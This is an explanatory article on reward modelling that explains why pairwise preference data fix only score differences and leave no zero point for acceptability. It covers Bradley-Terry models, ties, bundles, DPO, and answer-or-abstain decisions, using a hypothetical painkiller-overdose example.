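# Absolute acceptability judgments and pairwise preferences in reward data

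## How annotators' judgments become reward scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Companies that build AI chatbots train reward models on judgments by people or other AI systems, then use the scores to train a language model to produce more of the kind of response people prefer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

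Annotators' judgments take two main forms. In an absolute rating, the annotator judges one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or acceptable/unacceptable. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to a winner and a loser, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. But an annotator who finds both responses terrible can still say which is better, and that answer looks the same as one from an annotator who finds both excellent.

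### From a prompt to a comparison record

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA released for training reward models. The team took prompts that people had typed into chatbots and sampled responses to each from two different models out of a pool of 17. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no 0, and wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Annotators who did not want to pick a winner could only select "Neither response is valid".

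Annotators disagree, so the team had to combine several judgments of each pair into one. They kept the three judgments that agreed most and took their rounded average, but discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same procedure for an earlier dataset. In its example, four annotators answer −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three answers, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the pair is discarded. In both datasets, pairs whose average rounds to 0 are also excluded from reward-model training.

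*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual format of preference data as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Some datasets also include details such as the strength of the preference or a written critique, but the standard training method uses only the three texts and which response was preferred.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Training should produce a function that scores how good a response is, but the data record only which response won. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the problem in roughly these terms. The usual solution is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes each item has a hidden strength, and sets the probability that A beats B equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In *Reward Modeling*,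 a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert rewrites each strength as the exponential of a score, so the probability depends only on A's score minus B's score.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short video clips. They liken the clips' reward scores to Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two clips' scores gives the odds that a person prefers one to the other, just as the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

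One formula holds both the model and the training loss, which is the penalty that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss penalises the reward model according to how far the probability it assigns to the annotator's choice falls below 1.

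If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the chance is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Each comparison pulls the chosen score up and the rejected score down by equal amounts, and the pull weakens as the lead grows. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same loss as −5 and −7.

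The scorer is usually a converted language model. Developers attach a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. They run both responses through the model, subtract one score from the other, and adjust the network to lower the loss. Lambert notes that most developers go through the data only once because these models overfit quickly.

### What developers do with the scores

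The simplest use of reward scores is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. When Wang and colleagues trained chatbots with their HelpSteer3 reward models, they sampled four responses for each prompt and added a small penalty for diverging from the starting model.

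Developers also use scores to filter training data. They generate many candidate responses, keep the ones that score well, and train a language model on them. They may keep the best response for each prompt, or choose a cutoff and keep every response that scores above it.

### Two pairs with the same record

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller to give a small child. Response A states a dangerous overdose in clear, well-organised sentences. Response B states the same overdose in a muddle. An annotator has to say which is better and picks A for its clarity. (One could argue for B, on the ground that a parent is less likely to follow muddled instructions. Suppose the annotator picks A anyway.)

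A second prompt is an ordinary question with two correct answers, and response A is slightly clearer. The annotator picks A again.

| | Painkiller prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | Dangerous overdose, stated clearly | Correct answer, slightly clearer |
| Response B | Same overdose, stated confusingly | Correct answer, slightly less clear |
| Chosen | A | A |
| Rejected | B | B |

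Although the texts differ, the judgment in both columns is that the first response is preferred. If the two responses in each pair start with equal scores, the loss is also the same for both pairs, and training pushes up the score of the clear overdose answer as much as the score of the clear correct answer. Grading the strength of the preference does not help, because strength measures the difference between two responses and not how good either one is. An annotator could reasonably choose "slightly better" for both pairs.

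Other records can partly correct this problem. If an annotator preferred a correct dose to an overdose in another pair, the reward model can learn from that pair to score overdoses lower than correct doses. The painkiller record doesn't provide that information.

This pair would not have entered the HelpSteer3 dataset. The team told annotators to flag and skip any prompt asking for medical advice. If they had missed this one, the guidelines still called for "Neither response is valid" when neither response gives a correct answer, and the team removed every pair that even one annotator had marked that way. The overdose response would therefore not have gained from its clarity, but the reward model would not have learned that it was unacceptable either.

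### Bad pairs, ties, incomparable pairs and abstentions

Interfaces that let annotators decline to choose a winner often conflate several different judgments. An annotator who says that both painkiller responses are unacceptable is judging each one against a standard. The same annotator can still think A is better than B while wanting neither to reach a parent.

A tie is a judgment that two responses are equally good, whether both are superb or both are dreadful. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, ties are more common when the models are closely matched, as one would expect if a tie records closeness. Among the most evenly matched pairs of models, the median share of ties was 21.1%. Analysts either drop ties or count them as half a vote for each side, and Christiano and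 colleagues did the latter in training. An even split pulls the two scores together. Applied to the painkiller pair, it would teach the reward model that A and B are equally good, which the annotator does not believe, and both scores could still be high.

Datasets without a tie option can record ties as preferences. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators had to slightly prefer the shorter of two responses they considered tied, so some of the recorded preferences may be ties settled by length.

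Incomparability is harder to spot. One response might give the correct dose curtly, with no warnings, while another explains the dangers well but sends the parent to a pharmacist for the dose. An annotator might find neither better and yet not think them equal. A good test is to improve one response slightly, such as by fixing a clumsy sentence. If the two were exactly equal before, the annotator should now prefer the improved one. If the annotator still cannot choose, they were not equal. Christiano and colleagues gave their annotators separate buttons for "equally good" and "unable to compare", and left the "unable to compare" answers out of the database. They provided no button for saying that both clips were bad.

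An abstention records that the annotator felt unable to judge the responses. Someone who knows nothing about children's doses should decline to judge the painkiller pair, while a nurse should reject both responses. In the HelpSteer2 project, annotators could skip tasks they felt unable to rate. Some other projects use one option for both abstention and rejection. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit with the label "Both bad / cannot judge", which makes it impossible to tell afterwards which of the two an annotator meant. The annotators for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual chatbot, had separate options, with "Both bad" for two failed responses and "Incomprehensible prompt" for a request they could not interpret. However, their tie option was called "Both good", so two equally mediocre responses would probably have been recorded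 as good.

The meaning of Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" button is unclear. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces it alongside "tie" as an option for visitors who are unsure, which sounds like abstention. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reads it as a threshold judgment, which voters make when even the better answer falls short of what they will accept. The data in the 2026 paper favour the threshold reading. In votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose and the share naming a winner fell, while the share of ties held steady. Presumably many of the additional "both are bad" voters still had a favourite but could not record it with that button.

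### "Better" and "good enough"

The difference between ranking options and accepting them is much older than chatbots. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people facing complicated choices rarely compute the best option and often settle for one that meets a standard. He gives the example of a chess player who, instead of seeking a "best" move, "needs only to look for a 'good' move". Economists now call this satisficing, a term that Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, associate with the 1955 paper.

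Simon's other example is closer to the painkiller problem. A man selling his house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon anticipates the objection that any sensible seller would take $25,000 over $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. One of his replies is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next and can't use a ranking to decide. A ranking wouldn't be enough even if offers of $9,000 and $10,000 came in together, because he should refuse both and keep the house. In an earlier draft, Simon (1953) describes fixing the "zero point" at the seller's aspiration level, or at the price where he is indifferent between selling and not selling. In reward modelling, the zero point is the score that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, once something in the data fixes it.

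Simon also allowed the standard to have several parts. A person choosing between two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, but have no common unit for adding them up. Under Simon's rule, a job is acceptable only if it meets a minimum on every count, so a high salary does not make up for an intolerable climate.

### Why developers collect comparisons anyway

The most common reason given for collecting comparisons instead of ratings is that comparisons are easier. Christiano and colleagues say that people found comparisons easier to provide than numerical scores in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips. Lambert says in a lecture that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better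 one. This supports asking people to judge answers instead of writing them, but it doesn't favor comparisons over ratings, since a rating is also a judgment.

Another reason to use comparisons is that annotators lack a shared scale, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for Chatbot Arena because they found it difficult to set a consistent grading rubric across so many visitors. With comparisons, visitors only had to say which answer they preferred. Wang and colleagues add that a coarse scale hides differences, since two responses can both earn 3 out of 5 for helpfulness even though one is preferable.

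*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes pairwise comparisons as simple and a natural match for probabilistic models of choice, and notes that the Bradley-Terry loss needs no absolute labels. A team can therefore start collecting data without first deciding what a score of 4 means or how good a response must be to count as acceptable.

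## Why pairwise comparisons leave the zero point undetermined

The Bradley-Terry loss can be computed without absolute labels because it depends only on the difference between two scores. That difference contains no information about where acceptable responses begin. Statisticians and psychologists encountered this problem decades before anyone trained a reward model, while comparing things like drinks and birthday presents, and some found a way around it.

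### Adding a constant changes nothing

Take any reward model $r$ and make a second one, $r'$, by adding the same number $k$ to every score. The second model's predicted chance that the chosen response beats the rejected one is

$$
\begin{aligned}
P' &= \sigma\big(r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r)\big)\\
&= \sigma\big([r(x,y_c)+k] - [r(x,y_r)+k]\big)\\
&= \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = P
\end{aligned}
$$

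The first line applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the new model, the second writes out the new scores, and the two $k$'s cancel in the third. The loss on a comparison is $-\log P$, so the loss on each comparison and the total over any dataset also stay the same, a property called shift invariance.

Suppose one model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.731. Another model gives them scores of −5 and −6 and also predicts 0.731. If zero is the threshold for acceptability, both responses are acceptable under the first model and unacceptable under the second. Asking annotators to compare the responses can't show which model is right, because both models predict the same preferences.

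The original version of the model uses strengths instead of scores, and the free constant multiplies every strength rather than being added to every score. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the strengths are unique only up to a common factor. Subtracting 7 from every score multiplies every strength by about 0.0009, and this factor cancels when one strength is divided by the sum of two.

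Some psychologists describe these strengths as a ratio scale, the kind of scale that has a true zero, as weight does. Here, a strength of zero would mean that an item was never preferred to anything. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* reports an experiment in which the best-liked painting had 16 times the strength of the most disliked, a gap of 2.8 on the score scale. Every painting that sometimes wins has a positive strength, even if viewers hate it.

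Analysts usually set the zero point by convention. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) includes an example in which researchers asked 303 students in Vienna to consider every pair among six foreign universities and choose where they would rather spend a semester. Cattelan fits a model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one but still depends only on the gap between two scores, and sets Stockholm's score to zero. Another common convention is to make the scores sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The first column below shows Cattelan's estimates, and the other two show the same estimates after a shift.

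| University | Stockholm set to 0 | Scores sum to 0 | London set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.982 | 0.575 | 0 |
| Paris | 0.561 | 0.154 | −0.421 |
| Barcelona | 0.333 | −0.074 | −0.649 |
| St. Gallen | 0.325 | −0.082 | −0.657 |
| Milan | 0.240 | −0.167 | −0.742 |
| Stockholm | 0 | −0.407 | −0.982 |

London leads Paris by 0.421 in every column, so the chance that a student prefers London to Paris is always 66%. But the number of universities with negative scores is zero, four or five, depending on the column. The comparisons don't show whether the students would have been delighted to go to any of the six or wanted to stay in Vienna.

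### More comparisons do not help

Collecting more comparisons cannot determine the zero point, because two reward models that differ only by a constant make the same prediction for every pair of responses. Even if a developer knew the exact share of people who prefer each response to every other, those shares would determine only the differences between the responses' rewards.

Pairwise comparisons can therefore recover the true reward at best up to a constant. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove a result of this kind for neural networks that score an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a prompt and response. If the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and training gets close to the lowest possible loss, the learned gap between two responses approaches the true gap as the number of comparisons grows.

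Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. A 99% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% chance to a gap of 6.9, so for lopsided pairs a tiny error in the probability becomes a large error in the gap. Choosing closer pairs fixes this problem but still leaves the zero point undetermined.

### Ties and graded preferences

Letting annotators answer "much better" or "equally good" adds information, but only about the gap.

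For ties, Cattelan describes two standard extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. Write $d$ for A's score minus B's. The first, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, adds a positive number $\tau$:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(d-\tau), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-d-\tau)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\tau = 0.5$, scores of 2 and 1 give a 62% chance that A wins, 18% that B wins and 20% that they tie, and so do scores of −5 and −6. The second extension, from Davidson in 1970, uses a positive number $\nu$ to control how common ties are:

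$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

Again the two scores appear only through $d$, and a tie is most likely when $d$ is 0.

The threshold $\tau$ measures how far apart two options must seem before people pick a winner. In the university data, Cattelan's estimate of $\tau$ for the normal-curve version is 0.153, which implies that students facing two equally attractive universities would answer "no preference" about 12% of the time. This threshold does not supply the missing zero point, because it can't be used to tell whether the students would want to go to either university.

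Graded preferences also leave the zero point undetermined. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the first response. Training then uses 0.75 as the target probability, where an ordinary win would count as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The loss on that comparison is lowest when the first response scores about 1.1 higher than the second, since $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75. Scores of 1.1 and 0 have this gap, and so do scores of −8.9 and −10.

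These labels are still useful. Liu and colleagues found that finer grades made reward models more accurate on data both like and unlike the training data, as did including some ties. They also note that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. This lost information about the size of the gaps between responses, but the discarded labels could not have determined the zero point.

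Pairwise comparisons would leave the zero point undetermined even if annotators could state the exact size of the gap between two responses. Fang and colleagues describe a general family of comparison models that covers wins, ties and numerical margins, and in all of them the prediction depends on the difference between two scores. Psychologists would call the result an interval scale, like Celsius temperature, where differences are meaningful but the position of zero is a convention.

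### Counting the free constants

Reward data usually leave many more free constants than the one described so far. These can be counted by drawing each response as a dot and each comparison as a line between two dots. If the lines link $n$ responses into one group, the group has $n$ scores but only $n-1$ independent gaps between them, so one constant is free. If the dots fall into several groups with no lines between them, each group has its own free constant.

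Cattelan gives the example of two studies that compare different sets of drinks. An analyst can put their results on one scale only if at least one drink appears in both studies. If participants had instead rated each drink on a like/dislike scale, the analyst might be able to combine the studies without a shared drink.

In reward data, each prompt has its own undetermined zero point. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the standard setup, in which each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Adding a different constant $k(x)$ to the scores for each prompt $x$ therefore leaves the gap between any two compared responses unchanged. A dataset with 10,000 prompts and two responses to each has 20,000 scores, 10,000 gaps and 10,000 free constants. If annotators compare A with B and C with D for the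 same prompt, but never link the two pairs, that prompt has two free constants.

The earlier example had two comparisons, one between a clear and a muddled answer that both give a painkiller overdose, and one between two correct answers to an ordinary question. Neither comparison ranks a correct answer above an overdose, so scores of 5 and 4 for the overdoses and 1 and 0 for the correct answers fit exactly as well as 1 and 0 for the overdoses and 5 and 4 for the correct answers.

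A comparison between responses to different prompts would link their two groups of scores. If an annotator judged the less clear correct answer better than the clear overdose, for example, the two groups would share one undetermined constant instead of having one each. Linking all 10,000 groups takes at least 9,999 such comparisons, and even then every score could go up or down by 7 together without contradicting any of them.

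According to Fang and colleagues, removing this last constant requires an equation that sets a weighted sum of the scores to zero, with weights that do not add up to zero. "A's score equals zero" works because its only weight is 1. "A's score equals B's score" fails because its weights are +1 and −1, so adding the same constant to both scores cancels out. Any ordinary comparison has these same two weights, so further comparisons of single responses cannot remove the constant.

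Judgments against a fixed standard can determine the zero point. Suppose the chance that an annotator calls a response acceptable is $\sigma(r)$. A response with a score of 2 has an 88% chance and one with a score of −5 has a 0.7% chance, so models that differ by a constant shift make different predictions. A single judgment is weak evidence about where the zero point lies, so in practice a developer needs many, including some on responses close to it. If nothing links the prompts to each other, each prompt needs its own labels.

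### What happened when researchers compared across prompts

Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model does not require two responses to share a prompt. They compare across prompts to improve label quality, not to reduce the number of undetermined constants. Two responses from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make more mistakes in choosing between them. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality.

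Cross-prompt comparisons provably give at least as many correct labels on average as same-prompt comparisons, under two assumptions. The quality of responses to each prompt must follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, and annotators must become more accurate as the quality gap between two responses widens, with each increase in the gap helping less than the last. In a worked example with normally distributed quality, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly. With ten times the variance in quality, the same annotators label 84% correctly.

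The experiments used six language models, two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 40,000 comparisons per run. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses in best-of-N sampling than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses.

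But the annotator in these experiments was another reward model, which already had a score for every response to every prompt. Comparing a poem with an answer about a dose of medicine was no harder for it than comparing two poems. A person would have to decide what "better" means for such a pair, and different people might decide differently. Best-of-N also could not test whether the scale across prompts was right, because it only ranks responses to one prompt, and adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores leaves the ranking unchanged. The results are good evidence that cross-prompt labels can improve rankings, but much weaker evidence that people could use them to put all responses on one scale.

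### What sets the offset in a trained network

A trained reward model still gives each response a specific score, so something other than the comparisons must determine the offset. The score is usually $w \cdot h(x,y) + b$, where $h$ is the language model's internal state at the end of the text, expressed as a list of numbers, $w$ is a list of weights, and $b$ is a constant called the bias.

The bias adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels in the loss and comparisons never change it. If the developer starts it at 0, it stays at 0. The weights do change, but only in proportion to the difference between the two responses' internal states $h$. Suppose one number in $h$ records that the prompt is about medicine. It has the same value for both responses, so the comparison doesn't change its weight, and its random initial weight continues to raise or lower the score of every medical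 answer. Most developers also train the underlying language model, so $h$ changes too, and the offsets drift without the loss correcting them.

Features that differ within pairs are more useful. For example, once training on other pairs has given dangerous doses a negative weight, both painkiller responses score lower. Because one network scores every prompt, its scores for different prompts are less arbitrary than the count of free constants suggests. That count assumes that each response can have any score. But how far the network generalizes from one prompt to another depends on its design and training, and same-prompt comparisons don't test whether the resulting score level is right.

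Regularisation, which adds a penalty to discourage extreme values, can also choose an offset. Fang and colleagues mention ridge regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared scores. Scores of 2 and 1 have a penalty of 5, and −5 and −6 have a penalty of 61. The pair with the same gap and the lowest penalty is 0.5 and −0.5, with a penalty of 0.5. In general, when the gaps between scores are fixed, the penalty is smallest when the average score is zero. Neural networks more often use weight decay, which penalises the weights instead of the scores and so doesn't generally centre the scores at zero.

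### Why a centred score is not an acceptability score

A developer who wants scores to stay around zero can add a centring term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first part of the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, and the penalty depends only on their sum. So if the scores can take any value, the penalty removes the offset without changing the gap. The loss now has a preferred zero point for every pair.

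That zero is the midpoint of whichever two responses the annotator compared. Suppose the score gap is 1 in both the painkiller pair and the pair of correct answers. In each pair, the clearer response gets 0.5 and the other gets −0.5. A rule that accepted every score above zero would give the parent the clearly worded overdose and reject a correct answer for being slightly less clear. A network that generalises well might avoid this mistake, but the centring term would push its scores towards it.

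The midpoint also changes with the data. If the developer collects new comparisons of responses from a better language model, most of those responses might be acceptable, but the term will still push about half of the scores below zero.

### Locating a zero with bundles

Psychologists have long known that comparisons don't determine a zero point. In *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004), the psychometrician Ulf Böckenholt writes that comparisons have several advantages over ratings but cannot show whether either of two items is attractive. Cattelan adds that two people can express the same preferences even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

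Choices alone can be used to find an origin. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 lecture, described an experiment then in progress in which several hundred people chose among possible birthday presents. They compared single gifts and also said whether they would rather have gifts A and B together or gift C alone. Thurstone and Lyle Jones published a paper on the method in 1957, and Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, credits them with observing that comparisons involving pairs of options can identify the origin.

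Suppose the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, and write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three gifts' scores. If every score goes up by $k$, the bundle's lead over C becomes

$$(a+k) + (b+k) - (c+k) = (a+b-c) + k$$

The shift enters twice on one side and once on the other, so it no longer cancels. In Fang and colleagues' condition, the weights are +1, +1 and −1, which add up to 1.

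For example, suppose ordinary comparisons give A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 6, with an arbitrary zero, and people are indifferent between C and the bundle of A and B. After adding a constant $k$ to each score, $(3+k)+(2+k)$ must equal $6+k$, so $k$ is 1 and the gifts' values are 4, 3 and 7. A gift with a value of zero adds nothing to a bundle, and a gift with a negative value makes it worse.

This method assumes additivity, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. But two gifts can be worth more together than apart, like a record player and a record, or less, like two identical lamps. Thurstone expected that diminishing returns would probably not be noticeable with only four or five different objects. Even small departures from additivity matter, though. If the bundle in the example were worth 10% less than the sum of its parts, the correct shift would be 1.9 instead of 1.

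A later experiment gives some support for the method. In *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960) had people choose between lotteries for four of the birthday gifts, and measured each gift's value relative to receiving nothing. For instance, if someone is indifferent between gift B for certain and an even chance of gift A or nothing, B is worth half as much as A. The lotteries gave the same zero and unit as the earlier choices between single gifts and pairs. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods involve quite different choices, although four gifts is a small test.

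Chatbot responses are much less suited to bundling than gifts are. A second correct answer to the same question adds almost nothing to the first. If one response gives a correct dose and the other an overdose, the parent has to guess which is right, and two copies of the same overdose are hardly twice as bad as one. Combining two responses produces a third response, and adding the two scores does not predict its quality.

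Even if bundling worked, it would find the point at which a response is as good as no response, and a developer may want a higher standard. For example, a vague answer about children's doses that correctly warns against exceeding the label might be better than no answer but still not good enough to give a parent.

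## When the missing zero point changes what a system does

Most uses of reward scores compare responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores does not change these comparisons, so the developer can ignore the missing zero point. It matters when a system compares a score with something that does not shift with it, such as the value of giving no answer.

### Why reward maximisation does not need a zero

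Reinforcement learning on reward scores usually balances two aims. The language model should earn high scores, and it should stay close to the model that training started from. The second aim enters as a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

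Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the chance that the trained model gives response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The economist Joshua Gans derives the optimum in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The probabilities must add up to 1, so he adds a multiplier $\eta$ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

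$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right) + \eta = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Adding a constant $k(x)$ to every score for this prompt multiplies both each numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{k(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. The optimum therefore stays the same, even if each prompt has its own constant.

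Suppose the starting model gives only two responses to the parent's question about painkillers, each half the time. Both recommend an overdose, one clearly and the other in a muddled way. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model gives the clear response 73% of the time, whether the clear and muddled responses score 2 and 1 or −5 and −6.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) relies on this cancellation. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, describe it as a method that trains the language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Rearranging the optimum gives each response's score in terms of the two models' probabilities:

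$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. DPO can omit it because it depends only on the prompt and cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one response's score from the other's.

The remaining term, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is zero when training left a response's probability unchanged, but this zero isn't useful. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, some responses become more likely whenever others become less likely. So even if every response to a prompt is terrible, some will have positive scores unless training changed nothing.

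### Deciding when to stop sampling

Best-of-N sampling doesn't need a zero either, since the highest score stays the highest after a shift. More surprisingly, a system can decide whether to draw another response without one. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, use a classic rule from the economics of search. If each new response costs $c$, the system keeps sampling until its best score reaches the value $\tau$ at which the expected gain from one more draw equals the cost:

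$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r - \tau,\, 0)\big] = c$$

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt score 2, the other half score 0, and each draw costs 0.5. Then $\tau$ is 1, and the system stops at the first response that scores 2. If the scores were −5 and −7 instead, $\tau$ would be −6 and the system would stop at the same response. *BEACON* (2025) similarly weighs the best score so far against the cost of sampling.

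Kalayci and colleagues avoided a fixed score threshold because typical scores varied widely between prompts. Their benchmark is the 99th percentile of the scores for the same prompt. Their method matched the quality of ordinary best-of-N with 15–35% fewer responses in tests with four language models and two reward models.

They also convert each score into an "acceptance rate", meant to approximate the chance that a user accepts the response. Any response that reaches the prompt's benchmark gets 100%, which is reasonable if the best 1% of responses are good. But if every response to the parent recommends an overdose, the best-written ones still get 100%. The rule works well for deciding when more sampling is a waste of money, but it assumes that the system will always return a response.

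### Decisions that need a zero

The table lists common decisions and what happens to each when all the scores for one prompt shift by the same amount.

| Decision | What the system compares a score with | Can a shift change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Return the best of N responses | Other scores for the prompt | No |
| Train with a KL penalty | Other scores for the prompt | No |
| Stop or resample, if it must return something | Likely scores of further responses | No |
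| Answer or abstain | The value of saying nothing | Yes |
| Show a response or pass the question to a person | The value of the person's answer, minus its cost | Yes |
| Filter responses to many prompts with one cut-off | The cut-off | Yes |
| Add up several scores after a nonlinear transformation | Totals for other responses | Yes |
| Keep an average score within a limit | The limit | Yes |
| Continue a task or quit | The value of quitting | Yes |

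### Accept or regenerate

Gans gives a simple model of a system that has one response in hand and must either accept it or generate another. Accepting an acceptable response is worth 1, accepting an unacceptable one costs $c$, and regenerating costs $d$. If the response has probability $q$ of being acceptable, accepting it is worth $q - c(1-q)$ on average. The system should accept when this is at least $-d$, which rearranges to

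$$q \ge \frac{c-d}{1+c}$$

For a limerick request, a bad response might do no more harm than a good one does good, so $c = 1$. With $d = 0.5$, the system should accept any response with at least a 25% chance of being acceptable. For the painkiller question, $c$ might be 99, which raises the threshold to 98.5%.

The formula requires the probability that a response is acceptable, which comparisons can't provide. If $c = 9$ and $d = 0.5$, the threshold is 85%. If the developer converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a response that scores 2 has an 88% chance of being acceptable, and the system shows it. A second reward model that scores every response 1 point lower would give the same result for every comparison, but this response's chance would fall to 73%, so the system would regenerate.

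The model is a little too simple because it leaves out the value of the next response. If the next response were worth 0.5 on average, the threshold in the last example would rise from 85% to 90%, but the missing zero would be no less of a problem.

Gans recommends training the scorer to estimate the probability that a response is acceptable, then setting the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. A developer who later decides that overdoses are worse than first thought can raise the threshold without retraining the scorer. But the scorer has to learn from labels that mark each response as acceptable or unacceptable.

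### Abstaining and quitting

Adding a constant to the score of every answer can change whether a system should answer or say "I don't know", because the value of abstaining stays fixed. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give a correct answer $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p - \tau$ on average, so the system should answer only if $p$ exceeds $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.85$ and $p = 0.8$, answering loses 0.05 points on average, so the system should abstain. If every answer, right or wrong, scored 0.1 points more, answering would earn 0.05 points on average and the system should answer.

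Terven and colleagues trained a selector on 8,000 answers, each marked right or wrong, to decide which of a language model's answers to release. On trivia questions like those in training, it released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence. Of the answers released, 14.5% were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector again did better than the filter but scored worse than never answering. Absolute labels can therefore supply a useful zero point, but it may be in the wrong place for a different kind of question.

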